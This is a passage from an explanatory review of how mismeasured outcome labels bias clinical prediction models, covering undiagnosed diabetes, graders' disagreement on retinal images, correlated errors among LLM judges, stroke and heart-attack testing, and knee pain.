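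If the share of diabetes cases that go undiagnosed is uncertain, Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend varying it to see how much the predictions change. In Fang and colleagues' data, this share ranged from 23% to 61% among Asian Americans and people without access to health care. With a 14% base rate, a predicted 5% risk of diagnosis would become a 6.6% risk of disease at the lower end and 12.9% at the upper end. The share the developer chose could therefore determine whether a person qualifies for a scarce screening place.

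Developers who have blood tests for enough people can avoid the correction. *Use of Automated Machine Learning to Detect Undiagnosed Diabetes in US Adults* trained a model on cases that NHANES's tests had identified. A measurement model is more useful to developers who have diagnoses for a large population but blood tests for few or none of its members.

### Using test records instead of outside rates

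Medical records often show who was tested and how advanced a disease was when doctors found it. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses this information to estimate differences in diagnosis without an error rate from another source.

Their method, for diseases that get worse without treatment, uses a *hidden Markov model*, which treats each person as moving through unobserved stages, here from no disease to early and then late disease. A test reveals the current stage. Negative results help show how often doctors test each group, and if doctors find most of a group's cases at a late stage, they probably tested that group too little earlier. The researchers use the fitted model to estimate who would have been diagnosed if doctors had tested everyone as often as the best-monitored group, then train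 an ordinary prediction model on those estimates.

They applied the method to chronic kidney disease in 123,460 people in the UK. People with diabetes had about ten times the odds of getting the relevant urine test in any six-month period. Among people without diabetes, there were 1.55 times as many cases as an uncorrected model predicted. The correction lowered this ratio to 1.01, but the same hidden Markov model had generated the outcomes used for this check, so close agreement was almost guaranteed.

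The simulations are better evidence, because the researchers knew the true outcomes. In the under-tested group, the ratio of actual to expected cases fell from 1.34 to 1.01 when the method's assumptions held. When the tests missed 10% of early cases and 5% of late ones, it fell only from 1.33 to 1.20. The method also targets the diagnosis rate of the best-monitored group, which is below the true disease rate. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues estimate that doctors had still not diagnosed about 20% of kidney disease cases among people with diabetes by the end of the study.

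### Which people have the wrong label

Even a perfectly accurate error rate doesn't identify the people whose records are wrong. Among 1,000 uninsured people, a 14% disease rate and a 29% miss rate imply that 901 have no diagnosis and that 41 of those 901 have diabetes. The chance that any one of them is a missed case is:

0.14 × 0.29 / (0.14 × 0.29 + 0.86) = 4.5%

For insured people, it is 2.5%. A person's other features can refine these figures, but only a blood test can identify the 41 among the 901.

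In *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) study how label errors affect individual predictions. They define *regret* as a mismatch between whether a prediction looks wrong against the recorded label and whether it is wrong. For a woman with undiagnosed diabetes, a prediction that she is healthy looks right against her record, while a prediction that she has diabetes looks like a mistake. They prove that the expected rate of regret equals the probability that the label is wrong, given the features and the record, so no training method can remove it.

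To test this, they took five clinical datasets, treated the labels as true and changed 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels to negative. They then trained logistic regressions and neural networks with and without a correction for these errors. The correction used the known error rates to adjust the *loss*, the penalty for a wrong prediction, so that on average it matched the penalty under correct labels.

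With 40% of positive labels changed, the logistic regression results for 62,916 lung cancer patients were:

| | Errors ignored | Loss adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that were wrong | 43.0% | 31.1% |
| Regret | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| Wrong predictions among those that looked right | 23.4% | 11.3% |

(Nagaraj and colleagues define the last measure as a share of all predictions, but it would then be part of regret and couldn't exceed 19.7%. The numbers add up only as a share of the predictions that looked right.)

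The adjustment improved the model. Regret stayed the same because the records were no more accurate than before, but its makeup changed. Wrong predictions that looked right according to the records fell from about 16% of all patients to 7%, while correct predictions that looked wrong rose from about 3% to 13%.

Nagaraj and colleagues also estimate which predictions are least trustworthy. They repeatedly draw a plausible set of corrected labels, retrain the model and count how often its prediction for a person disagrees with that person's redrawn label. In one dataset on shock, with 20% of positive labels changed, they used this measure to withhold the 40% of predictions that seemed least reliable. The error rate among the rest was 6.6% lower than when they used the model's ordinary confidence to choose which predictions to withhold. The method assumes the label error rates are correct, so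 it has the same weakness as the threshold model.

They say everyone whose label might be wrong is subject to a "lottery of mistakes". When just 5% of positive labels in the lung cancer data were changed, 52.7% of patients were subject to this lottery, but only 2.5% had a wrong label. The 52.7% figure is a poor guide to harm because it counts patients with a tiny chance of a wrong label the same as those with a large one.

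Regret is a fairly mild problem in diabetes screening. A well-calibrated 5% risk is a good reason to offer someone a blood test even if nobody knows whether they have diabetes, and the test should largely settle whether they do. Regret matters more when a prediction leads directly to treatment or a refusal of care, or when a hospital judges a model by how often it agrees with past diagnoses.

### Using group membership in the correction

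The threshold model requires data on who is uninsured. Race also affects diagnosis, and Asian Americans with diabetes are among the people most likely to be undiagnosed. A separate threshold for them would give an Asian patient a higher predicted risk than a White patient with otherwise identical records, and US law protects race much more strongly than insurance status.

Mikhaeil and colleagues warn that using protected characteristics in this way may violate the doctrine of "no disparate treatment", citing the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution. They do not think the conflict can be resolved in general. But leaving race out can make a model underestimate some patients' risk. Coots and colleagues found that among Asian patients whom a model without race placed at a 1% risk, about 2% had diabetes. Adding family history, income, insurance status and other features did not solve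 the problem.

Critics worry that race-based predictions encourage the belief that racial differences are biological, or stigmatise people who are already marginalised. Coots and colleagues conclude that the clinical benefit may be too small to justify using race if there are strong reasons against it. For Asian Americans, they estimate the average gain at less than $8 per person.

A developer could also use race to correct the training labels and then leave it out of the final model. Suppose Asian and White patients with the same other features have the same true risk, but doctors miss more of the Asian patients' cases. If the developer uses the right error rate for each group, the corrected labels would show equal risks, and a model trained on them without race would be right for both groups. If the true risks differ, the model would predict the average of the two and still underestimate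 the risk for the higher-risk group. Using race in training could also face legal challenges, even if the final model leaves it out.

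## Medical images: labels from several fallible graders

A blood test can largely settle whether someone has diabetes, but it can't show whether the disease has damaged their eyes. To look for this damage, called *diabetic retinopathy*, doctors photograph the retina and grade the damage as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Specialists often disagree about the same photograph, and a model trained on their grades also learns their mistakes.

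If several people grade each photograph, researchers can use their disagreements to estimate how often each grader is wrong without knowing the right answers, as long as the graders don't tend to make the same mistakes.

### Where a majority vote goes wrong

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade 1,813 photographs separately, then discuss every disagreement until they reached a consensus. They agreed that 210 photographs showed moderate or worse retinopathy. Individual specialists had identified 74% to 82% of these when grading separately, and the majority vote of their separate grades had identified 88%.

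The discussions changed 113 of the majority grades, raising 97 of them. Most of the wrong grades were too low because early signs of disease are easy to overlook. A separate panel of three ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and their majority grade differed from the consensus 193 times. In 69 of these cases the reason was missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the retina's blood vessels. When most graders overlook a sign, adding graders makes the majority less likely to catch it. If each grader has a 40% chance of spotting it, a majority of three will spot it 35% of the time, and a majority of nine only 27%.

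The ophthalmologists' false alarms were also far from independent. About 1,600 photographs showed less than moderate disease, and the three ophthalmologists individually graded 0.9%, 2.1% and 2.5% of them as moderate or worse. If their errors had been independent, a majority would have made this mistake on one or two photographs. A majority made it on 31, or 1.9%, which is no better than the average ophthalmologist working alone. Dust and lens marks caused some of the overgrading, because they resemble disease and look the same to every grader. The missed cases were much closer to independent. The majority caught 84% of moderate or worse cases, compared with the 85% expected from independent errors.

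The consensus may also be wrong. The specialists discussed only the photographs they had disagreed about, so any mistake that all three made at the start remained in the consensus.

### Estimating error rates without the right answers

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate graders' error rates when nobody knows the patient's true condition. According to *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988), Dawid and Skene studied five anaesthetists who had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery.

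Their latent-class model treats the true answer as a hidden category. For yes/no grades, each grader has their own sensitivity and specificity. Like the factor models for continuous health indicators, the model assumes conditional independence, meaning that among images with the same true answer, graders' mistakes are independent of one another.

The estimation often starts from the majority vote, then alternates between two steps until the numbers stop changing:

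1. Use the current prevalence and error rates to calculate the probability that each image is a true case.
2. Use those probabilities to re-estimate the prevalence and error rates. An image with a 78% probability counts as 0.78 of a case and 0.22 of a non-case.

Suppose the prevalence is 20%, and each of three graders has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. Two graders label an image a case and one does not. A true case produces these votes with probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0256 and a non-case with probability 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0072, so the image has a 78% chance of being a case. If the dissenting grader had a sensitivity of 0.95, the chance would be only 47%, but a majority vote would still label the image a case.

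Swapping cases and non-cases throughout the model fits the data equally well, so researchers must also assume that the graders do better than chance.

### How many graders are enough

With yes/no grades, the unknowns are the prevalence and two error rates per grader. The data are the shares of images with each pattern of votes, one of which is redundant because the shares add up to 100%. Walter and Irwig give the counts:

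| Graders | Unknowns | Independent frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Three graders are therefore the minimum. In the example above, each grader says yes to 24% of images (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1). Any two given graders both say yes to 13.6% (0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.1²), and all three say yes to 10.32% (0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.1³).

A researcher who has only these frequencies and knows that the graders are equally accurate cannot determine the prevalence. The figures of 24% and 13.6% fit the true prevalence of 20%, but they also fit a prevalence of 42% with a sensitivity of 0.57 and no false positives, or a prevalence of 12% with perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 0.86. Adding more images would not help the researcher distinguish between these explanations. Adding a third grader would, because all three would agree on yes in 7.7% of images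 under the 42% explanation and 12.2% under the 12% explanation.

To find the exact answer, write s for the sensitivity, f for the false positive rate, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the three frequencies. Each image's chance of a yes, x, is either s or f, so (x − s)(x − f) = 0 for every image. Averaging this equation over all images, then doing so again after multiplying it by x, gives:

p₂ = (s + f)p₁ − sf

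p₃ = (s + f)p₂ − sf × p₁

With the frequencies above, s + f = 0.9 and sf = 0.08, so s is 0.8 and f is 0.1. The prevalence is then (0.24 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1), or 20%.

Two graders can be enough to estimate error rates if they work in two populations. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, showed this for two tests given to the same people. Each population supplies three frequencies, and the total of six matches the number of unknowns: four error rates and two prevalences. The prevalences must differ, and each test must have the same error rates in both populations. The second condition could fail if one population came from a specialist clinic and the other from routine screening, because the clinic's patients may have more advanced disease, which is easier to see.

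Walter and Irwig applied the three-grader model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists looked for thickening of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. All three reported it in 34 men, and one or two reported it in another 145. When Walter and Irwig treated the majority vote as the truth, the radiologists appeared to miss 14%, 25% and 16% of cases. The latent-class model put these rates at 24%, 36% and 25%. A majority vote makes graders look better than they are because each grader's vote helps decide what counts as correct. However, the model's estimates are rough even with 1,692 men, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points.

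### When graders share a mistake

Suppose that 5% of the healthy images in the example have a dust spot that all three graders mistake for disease. Solving the same equations with the new frequencies gives the wrong answers:

| | Truth | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 23.2% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.855 | 0.90 |

Under conditional independence, three graders rarely all say yes unless disease is present, so the model classifies most of the dusty images as cases. This makes the graders look more accurate than they are. Shared misses have the same effect on apparent accuracy, but they lower the estimated prevalence, because the model classifies diseased images as healthy when no grader can see the disease.

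The wrong answers fit the data perfectly because three graders supply only as many frequencies as there are unknowns. A fourth grader adds enough frequencies to test whether the graders' errors are independent, but passing the test does not prove that they are. If each grader independently mistook dusty images for disease 80% of the time, and also recognised real disease 80% of the time, no number of graders would reveal the mistake.

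Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that if errors can depend on each other in any way, every prevalence from 0% to 100% fits the data. The graders might, after all, be agreeing about something unrelated to the disease. Outside information on accuracy narrows the range. If a grader says yes to a share w of images, and has a sensitivity of at least a and a specificity of at least b, then:

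(w + b − 1) / b ≤ prevalence ≤ w / a

If a grader says yes to 24% of images and has a sensitivity of at least 0.8 and a specificity of at least 0.9, the prevalence is between 15.6% and 30%. This is an example of *partial identification*, in which even unlimited data can only narrow a quantity to a range. The range holds regardless of how the graders' errors are related.

### Checking a random subsample

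The alternative is to verify the true answer for a small random sample of images. In the dusty example, about 20 of 500 verified images would be healthy ones that all three graders had called diseased, so the shared mistake would be obvious.

The graders' votes remain useful. In a very large collection, the majority would say yes to 24.0% of images. Judging by the verified sample, this would be about 4 points too high, and subtracting the error gives an estimate near 20%. This estimate has a standard error of 1.3 points, compared with 1.8 points from the 500 verified answers alone. Reaching 1.3 points without the votes would take about 1,000 verified images.

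| | Several graders, no verified answers | Random verified subsample |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | Graders' errors are independent given the truth | Verified answers are right and the sample is random |
| Main cost | At least three grades per image, or two in two populations | A better test or expert panel for a few hundred images |
| Can it detect shared mistakes? | Not with three graders; sometimes with four or more | Yes, unless the verifiers make them too |

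A random subsample is the safer choice when a trustworthy answer exists, because its main assumption is partly under the researcher's control. But many verified samples are not random. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* that doctors usually confirm only positive results, which leaves missed cases undiscovered. In *proxymate*, Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) give the example of a review queue that contains too much flagged content, and recommend reweighting such samples. They also prove that correcting an already adequate proxy adds error, because it brings in the noise of a small sample.

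The verified answer may also be wrong. Obradović (2022) points out that comparing a test with an imperfect reference test gives only its "apparent" accuracy, and derives the narrowest possible bounds on its true accuracy. In eye screening, a consensus of specialists could repeat the graders' mistakes. A better scan could avoid some of these mistakes, but no image shows how a patient feels. For that reason, researchers have trained a knee X-ray model on patients' reported pain instead of radiologists' grades.

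Expert checking can help even when it covers little of the data. Krause and colleagues had specialists agree on grades for 3,737 photographs, equal to 0.22% of the training set, and used those grades to choose the model's settings. Together with sharper images and more training data, this raised the model's AUC for moderate or worse retinopathy from 0.942 to 0.986.

### Using unreliable labels without verified ones

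Two methods from 2026 go beyond estimating error rates. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, use several graders' labels to check and improve the calibration of an existing model. They replace each label, 1 for yes and 0 for no, with a corrected value:

(label − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, a yes becomes 1.29 and a no becomes −0.14. Although neither value is a sensible label for a single image, the corrected labels average 1 among true cases and 0 among non-cases. Their average among images with similar predicted risks therefore estimates the true rate of disease in that group.

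Hanada and Futami estimate the error rates with Dawid and Skene's model when there are three or more graders. With two, they adapt Hui and Walter's design, using images with high and low predicted risks as the two populations. Either way, they assume that among images with the same true answer, graders' errors are independent of each other and equally common at every predicted risk. The second assumption is doubtful for eye photographs, since borderline disease is probably harder for both the graders and the model to classify.

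Hanada and Futami tested the method on four datasets with simulated graders. On an income dataset, the model's predictions were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points. Recalibrating them to the graders' average labels raised the error to 9.2 points, while using corrected labels lowered it to 0.8. These conditions favoured the method because the simulated graders' errors were independent. They also tested it on photographs of animals and vehicles, each labelled by three people. Recalibrating to the average labels made the model look better when judged by those labels but worse when judged by the reference labels. Using corrected labels had the opposite effect on both measures.

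*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* proposes a method for using AI-generated labels in a regression. The method needs at least three labels per item and allows error rates to vary with the item's observed features, such as a text's length or difficulty. The labels' errors may be correlated through these features but must otherwise be independent.

The method corrects each label with the same formula, then combines the results. For three corrected labels M₁, M₂ and M₃, the combination is:

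M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃

This protects against a mistake in one label's estimated error rates. If M₁ averages 1.1 among true cases instead of 1, and the other two correctly average 1, the combination still averages 1.1 + 1.1 + 1 − 2.2 = 1.

In simulations based on 12,973 political advertisements, the 95% confidence intervals from regressions that used the majority vote of three labels contained the true value 1.8% of the time. The new method's intervals contained it 94.8% of the time, but again the simulated errors were independent.

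A test with real labels used 1,412 online complaints in China to study whether officials conceal accusations of wrongdoing. Expert labels for every complaint gave a regression coefficient of −1.04. Labels from single language models gave coefficients from −1.87 to −0.39. The new method combined three sets of language-model labels and gave −0.84, while a method that also used 500 expert labels gave −1.28. Over repeated samples, the new method's 95% intervals contained the expert result 86% of the time, compared with 98% for the method with expert labels. The shortfall from 95% may reflect shared errors, as two of the three sets came from GPT models. Researchers with some expert labels can combine the two methods and so avoid assuming independence.

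### Language models as graders

It is particularly doubtful that language models make independent errors, since they often share training data and methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

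If n graders' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent graders. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth only 2.2 independent graders. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent graders would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The majority vote was 72.0% accurate and the best single model 71.8%. Dawid and Skene's method and weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent graders would have achieved. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as the truth, but people disagreed about many items, so some shared errors may have been reasonable answers.

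Newer models are more accurate but not more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. On one benchmark the three models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would be. Adding weaker models can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate. A mixed panel of eleven models was equivalent to 3.8 independent graders, compared with 1.4 for these three, but its majority vote was right less often (91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3%).

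Some newer methods model the shared errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) estimates how strongly judges' answers depend on each other, and *JABER* (2026) jointly estimates whether a label is correct and whether the judges share a persistent bias. But Chen, Rambachan and Tamer's result still applies, so without verified answers these methods must assume something about how the errors are related. Hossain and colleagues instead recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the models' accuracy and find their shared mistakes.

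## Stroke, heart attack and knee pain: outcomes recorded through clinical judgement

Graders can label a photograph of the eye only if somebody has taken one. In ordinary hospital records, doctors' judgement affects both whether a patient is tested and what is recorded afterwards.

### From illness to a recorded diagnosis

A stroke enters a hospital's data only if the person seeks care, a doctor orders a brain scan, the doctor makes the right diagnosis and someone enters the right billing code. If there are no false positives, the chance of a recorded stroke is a product:

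recorded risk = true risk × P(seeks care) × P(tested) × P(diagnosed) × P(coded)

Each probability applies to people who have had a stroke and got through the earlier steps. Suppose two people each have a 2% risk of stroke. The first sees doctors often and, after a stroke, would have a 0.9 probability of going to hospital and a 0.9 probability of being scanned there. For the second, who rarely sees doctors, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.75. If the last two steps each succeed 95% of the time for both people, their recorded risks are 1.46% and 0.81%. A model that learned the records perfectly would rate the first person's risk 1.8 times as high as the second's.

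Features that models commonly use can affect whether people seek care, and therefore whether a stroke is diagnosed. HCPLive's *Educate Your Patients on the Common Signs* describes a survey in which 2,124 people reported at least one stroke symptom but had no confirmed diagnosis. Of these, 51.4% had not sought medical care. People with heart disease or high blood pressure were more likely to have sought care. Both conditions also raise the true risk of stroke, so a model trained on diagnoses would exaggerate their importance.

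Among people who reach a hospital, whether a stroke is diagnosed depends heavily on who gets a scan. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, studied 1.37 million emergency visits in Florida by people with possible stroke symptoms. Doctors missed 28% of strokes among Black patients and 16% among other patients. Differences in testing accounted for more than 90% of this disparity. Among adequately tested stroke patients, the rate of misdiagnosis did not differ significantly by race.

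Philip and Ozkaya identified missed strokes from return visits, because a patient sent home with a stroke often comes back soon. Someone who died at home or never returned would count as not having had a stroke, so the true miss rates are probably higher.

*A Machine Learning Approach to Support Urgent Stroke Triage Using Administrative Data* presents a stroke model built on hospital records and suggests using it in emergency departments with few resources. It notes that Black people, Hispanic people, women and people in rural areas are less likely to get a timely diagnosis. If a hospital never recorded a patient's stroke, a model trained on its records would learn to treat that patient as healthy.

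### What a stroke model learned

Mullainathan and Obermeyer warned in 2017 that algorithms can magnify errors in health data, drawing on a stroke model they had built. They used records from a large academic hospital's emergency department to predict which patients would soon have a recorded stroke. Some of the strongest predictors made medical sense, such as an earlier stroke or a history of cardiovascular disease. Others were odd: an accidental injury, an abnormal breast finding, colon cancer screening and acute sinusitis.

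There is no obvious biological reason for a breast abnormality to predict a stroke. All four odd predictors get into a record when someone goes to a doctor, often for a problem that other people would ignore or put off. Mullainathan and Obermeyer read them as signs of heavy use of care. A person who sees a doctor about sinusitis is also more likely to see one about sudden numbness. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to watch for stroke would give extra attention to people who already get a lot of care.

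Some of the predictors have other possible explanations. A fall might result from an earlier stroke that nobody noticed, a doctor might mistake the headache of a stroke for sinusitis, and colon cancer screening might act as a proxy for age if the model handles age crudely. Patients who get all their care at one hospital also have fuller records there of both minor problems and strokes, even if they use no more care than people who divide their visits between hospitals. The ranking of the variables is also partly arbitrary when many of them carry similar information.

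Of the explanations considered here, only heavy use of health care and fuller records account for every variable on the list, and both are measurement problems. A hospital could test them by checking whether the unexpected variables predict mild strokes much better than strokes that kill or paralyse. If so, the variables are probably predicting who gets a diagnosis, since few people can ignore a severe stroke.

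### Heart attacks and selective labels

Hospitals lack test results for untested patients, just as employers lack ratings for rejected applicants. This is called the *selective labels* problem. Counting untested patients as healthy would repeat the error in diabetes records, but if they are left out, the model estimates E[Y|X, tested], while a doctor deciding whom to test needs E[Y|X]. The two differ if doctors chose whom to test using information missing from the data, such as how ill the patient looked.

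Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied this problem in tests for a new blockage in the heart's arteries, using data from 246,265 emergency visits to a leading US hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterisation, which shows the arteries on X-rays, after 2.9% of visits. The researchers counted a test as positive if the patient then received a stent or bypass surgery, as 14.6% of those tested did.

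In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, a talk on the study, Obermeyer (2023) treats the definition of a heart attack as a question about data, because a model has to predict a particular variable. Doctors' suspicions would have been a poor target. The simple model that best matched doctors' decisions to test used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. Doctors also gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain, and a model trained on their decisions would learn to do the same.

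The full model worked well on tested patients it had not seen, with the share of positive tests rising from 1% in the lowest-risk tenth to 55% in the highest. Testing looked worthwhile on average, at $89,714 per year of life saved, but 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, a common limit for cost-effectiveness.

The predictions were much too high for untested patients. They implied that testing the high-risk ones would find another 2,738 positives, ten times the 266 that doctors had found in the same part of the data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider this implausible. For some patients, they could add the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity that the doctors had seen but that was not among the model's inputs. Adding it lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of patients, including all of the highest-risk untested ones.

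They therefore used the model only to group patients, and judged the doctors' decisions by what happened next. If tests in a group rarely come back positive, doctors are testing that group too much. If untested patients in a group often develop serious heart problems, doctors are testing that group too little. Neither judgement requires guessing the result of a test that was never done. A less accurate model would find fewer of the doctors' mistakes, but it would not make good decisions look like mistakes.

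For untested patients, the researchers counted adverse events in the next 30 days: heart damage or a late diagnosis of a blockage, a dangerous heart rhythm, or death. Under widely used clinical rules, doctors should consider testing when the risk of such events is above 2%.

| Untested patients | Adverse events within 30 days |
|---|---|
| All eligible patients | 1.1% |
| Second-highest tenth of predicted risk | 6.8% |
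| Highest tenth of predicted risk | 15.6% |
| Highest quarter, no ECG | 4.3% |
| Highest quarter, no troponin test | 6.6% |

(The cut-offs for these groups come from the tested patients, so the highest tenth contains only 0.15% of the untested ones.)

The last two rows are evidence against the possibility that doctors recognised the danger but judged the patients too frail for treatment. Anyone a doctor suspects of having a blockage should get an ECG and a blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Patients who did not get one of these tests still had event rates well above 2%.

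The follow-up data also have gaps. Data on deaths came from Social Security records, but the hospital recorded other events only if patients returned to the same health system. The missing events make the rates too low, so the high-risk groups may have been in more danger than the table suggests. These gaps could also hide under-testing in groups that tend to seek care elsewhere.

Differences between shifts provide more direct evidence. The staff who assess arriving patients vary in how readily they raise the possibility of a heart problem, so a patient's chance of being tested depends partly on who is on duty. On average, health did not differ significantly between patients who arrived at similar times on shifts with high and low testing rates. Among the highest-risk fifth of patients, however, the one-year death rate was about 2.5 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than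 on the lowest, or about a third lower.

The direction of this result is more credible than its size. In the study's example of a high-risk patient arriving on a Monday evening, the highest-testing shifts test 19.9% of such patients and the lowest 16.8%. If this 3.1-point gap lowered mortality by 2.6 points, as the paper reports, about five in every six extra tests would have to prevent a death within a year. Another calculation in the study gives larger differences between shifts, which would make the effect of each test less extreme. But teams that test more may also provide better care in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that better care in general would have helped patients at all levels of risk, not just those at high risk.

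Estimates of under-testing also vary with the assumptions, with the missing tests amounting to between 15.6% and 99.5% of the number doctors already carry out. A replication in 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients found that 52.6% of tests were poor value and that the missing tests amounted to at least 17.9% of the current number.

The study is strong evidence that doctors test some of the wrong people, but it doesn't produce an accurate risk score for everyone. Comparing shifts provides no evidence about patients who would go untested even on the shifts with the highest testing rates.

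### Knee pain: replacing the expert's label with the patient's

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in White British populations. Black patients report more knee pain than White patients with the same grade. Stress or other factors outside the knee may worsen Black patients' pain, or the grade may miss damage that causes it.

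In 2021, Emma Pierson and four co-authors investigated this by changing the label. They trained a neural network on X-rays from 2,877 patients to predict the pain that each patient reported in each knee, scored from 0 to 100. The network also learned to predict the radiologists' grades as a secondary task. The researchers tested it on 1,295 other patients.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Share explained by radiologists' grade | Share explained by the network |
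|---|---|---|---|
| Black and non-Black patients | 10.6 points | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 points | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 points | 8% | 30% |

According to slides on the study published by the National Academies, if the image predicts the pain, the pain is in the knee. This holds unless the image also reveals something else related to pain, such as race. A network that recognised Black patients' X-rays and predicted more pain for them would explain part of the racial gap without finding any damage.

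The network still predicted pain better than the grades did within racial groups. Retraining it without any Black patients is a stronger check, because that network could not have learned to associate being Black with pain. It still explained about a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the grades did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples explained 4.9 times as much as the grades on average. The difference could come from types of damage that are more common in Black patients, or partly from recognising race.

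Reported pain is arguably the better target, since relieving pain is a main purpose of knee surgery. Other people's estimates of a patient's pain can be biased. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study in which half of a sample of White medical trainees endorsed false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people. Trainees who endorsed these beliefs tended to rate Black patients' pain lower.

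But patients' reports are also a proxy. *Deciphering knee osteoarthritis diagnostic features with explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) notes that the symptoms patients perceive vary with education, culture and geography, so two people with equally damaged knees may give different pain scores. Predicting pain from the X-ray alone reduces this problem, because the network cannot learn reporting differences unrelated to anything in the image.

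Doctors can ask patients how much pain they are in, so the network is useful as a new measure of knee damage rather than of pain. If surgeons required both severe pain and severe damage, replacing the grade with the network's measure would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. The study did not test whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery, and the network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. The best target for decisions about surgery would be how much an operation reduces pain. Hospitals can observe that only in patients whom surgeons chose to operate on, so selective labels would be a problem here too.

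### The diagnosis under ideal testing

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that clinicians usually want to predict what would happen in circumstances that differ from the real ones. A doctor deciding whom to refer for a skin biopsy wants to know what diagnosis each patient would get if everyone had timely and accurate testing. Hospital records contain the diagnoses patients actually got, and Black patients in the US typically get theirs at a later stage of the disease. Even if every biopsy result is correct, a model that predicts these recorded diagnoses perfectly may not predict what the doctor wants to know. Tal calls this mismatch *target specification bias*.

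Tal uses "label bias" more narrowly, for errors such as a test missing a tumour, and "proxy bias" for predicting a different kind of quantity, such as cost instead of illness. Target specification bias can remain after a developer has fixed both. Tal adds that better data tend to increase this bias, because the patterns behind it are real. Target specification bias also covers outcomes that treatment has changed, such as when pneumonia patients with asthma died less often because hospitals treated them more intensively.

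Tal's remedy comes from metrology, the science of measurement. Physicists define the second using a caesium atom free from all outside influences, which no laboratory can provide. They therefore estimate how far each atomic clock departs from the ideal, for example by varying the density of the atoms and calculating what the clock's frequency would be at zero density. They include the remaining uncertainty in the clock's stated accuracy. In a hospital, the equivalent would be to study how diagnoses change with the amount of testing, estimate what full testing would find and judge the model against that estimate.

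The comparison between emergency shifts is a limited version of this, since no shift came close to testing everyone. The kidney disease correction by Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues is also limited, since it uses the best-monitored group as its standard.

Tal's concept adds less for diagnosis than for treatment. A patient either has cancer or doesn't, so a missed tumour can also be described as an ordinary label error. The concept's main practical benefit is that developers must specify which test they mean, how soon it should happen and who should get it. However, Tal's claim that comparing predictions with labels overestimates accuracy is too general, because random label errors have the opposite effect.

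### Predicting illness or predicting its recognition

Clinical judgement can affect a model's inputs as well as its labels. A doctor who orders a blood culture probably already suspects an infection. A model that uses the order as an input may be good at predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but it won't warn the doctor of anything new. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out that standard checks for leaked information miss this problem, because the order was already in the record when the model made its prediction.

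They cite an evaluation of an early sepsis model from Epic, which makes hospital record systems. The model's AUC was 0.62 when researchers used all its predictions from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they excluded predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment. A newer version's AUC fell much less, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, when the evaluation stopped at the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. Yang and colleagues warn that such drops do not measure how much a model relies on doctors' judgement, because excluding predictions also changes the mix of patients.

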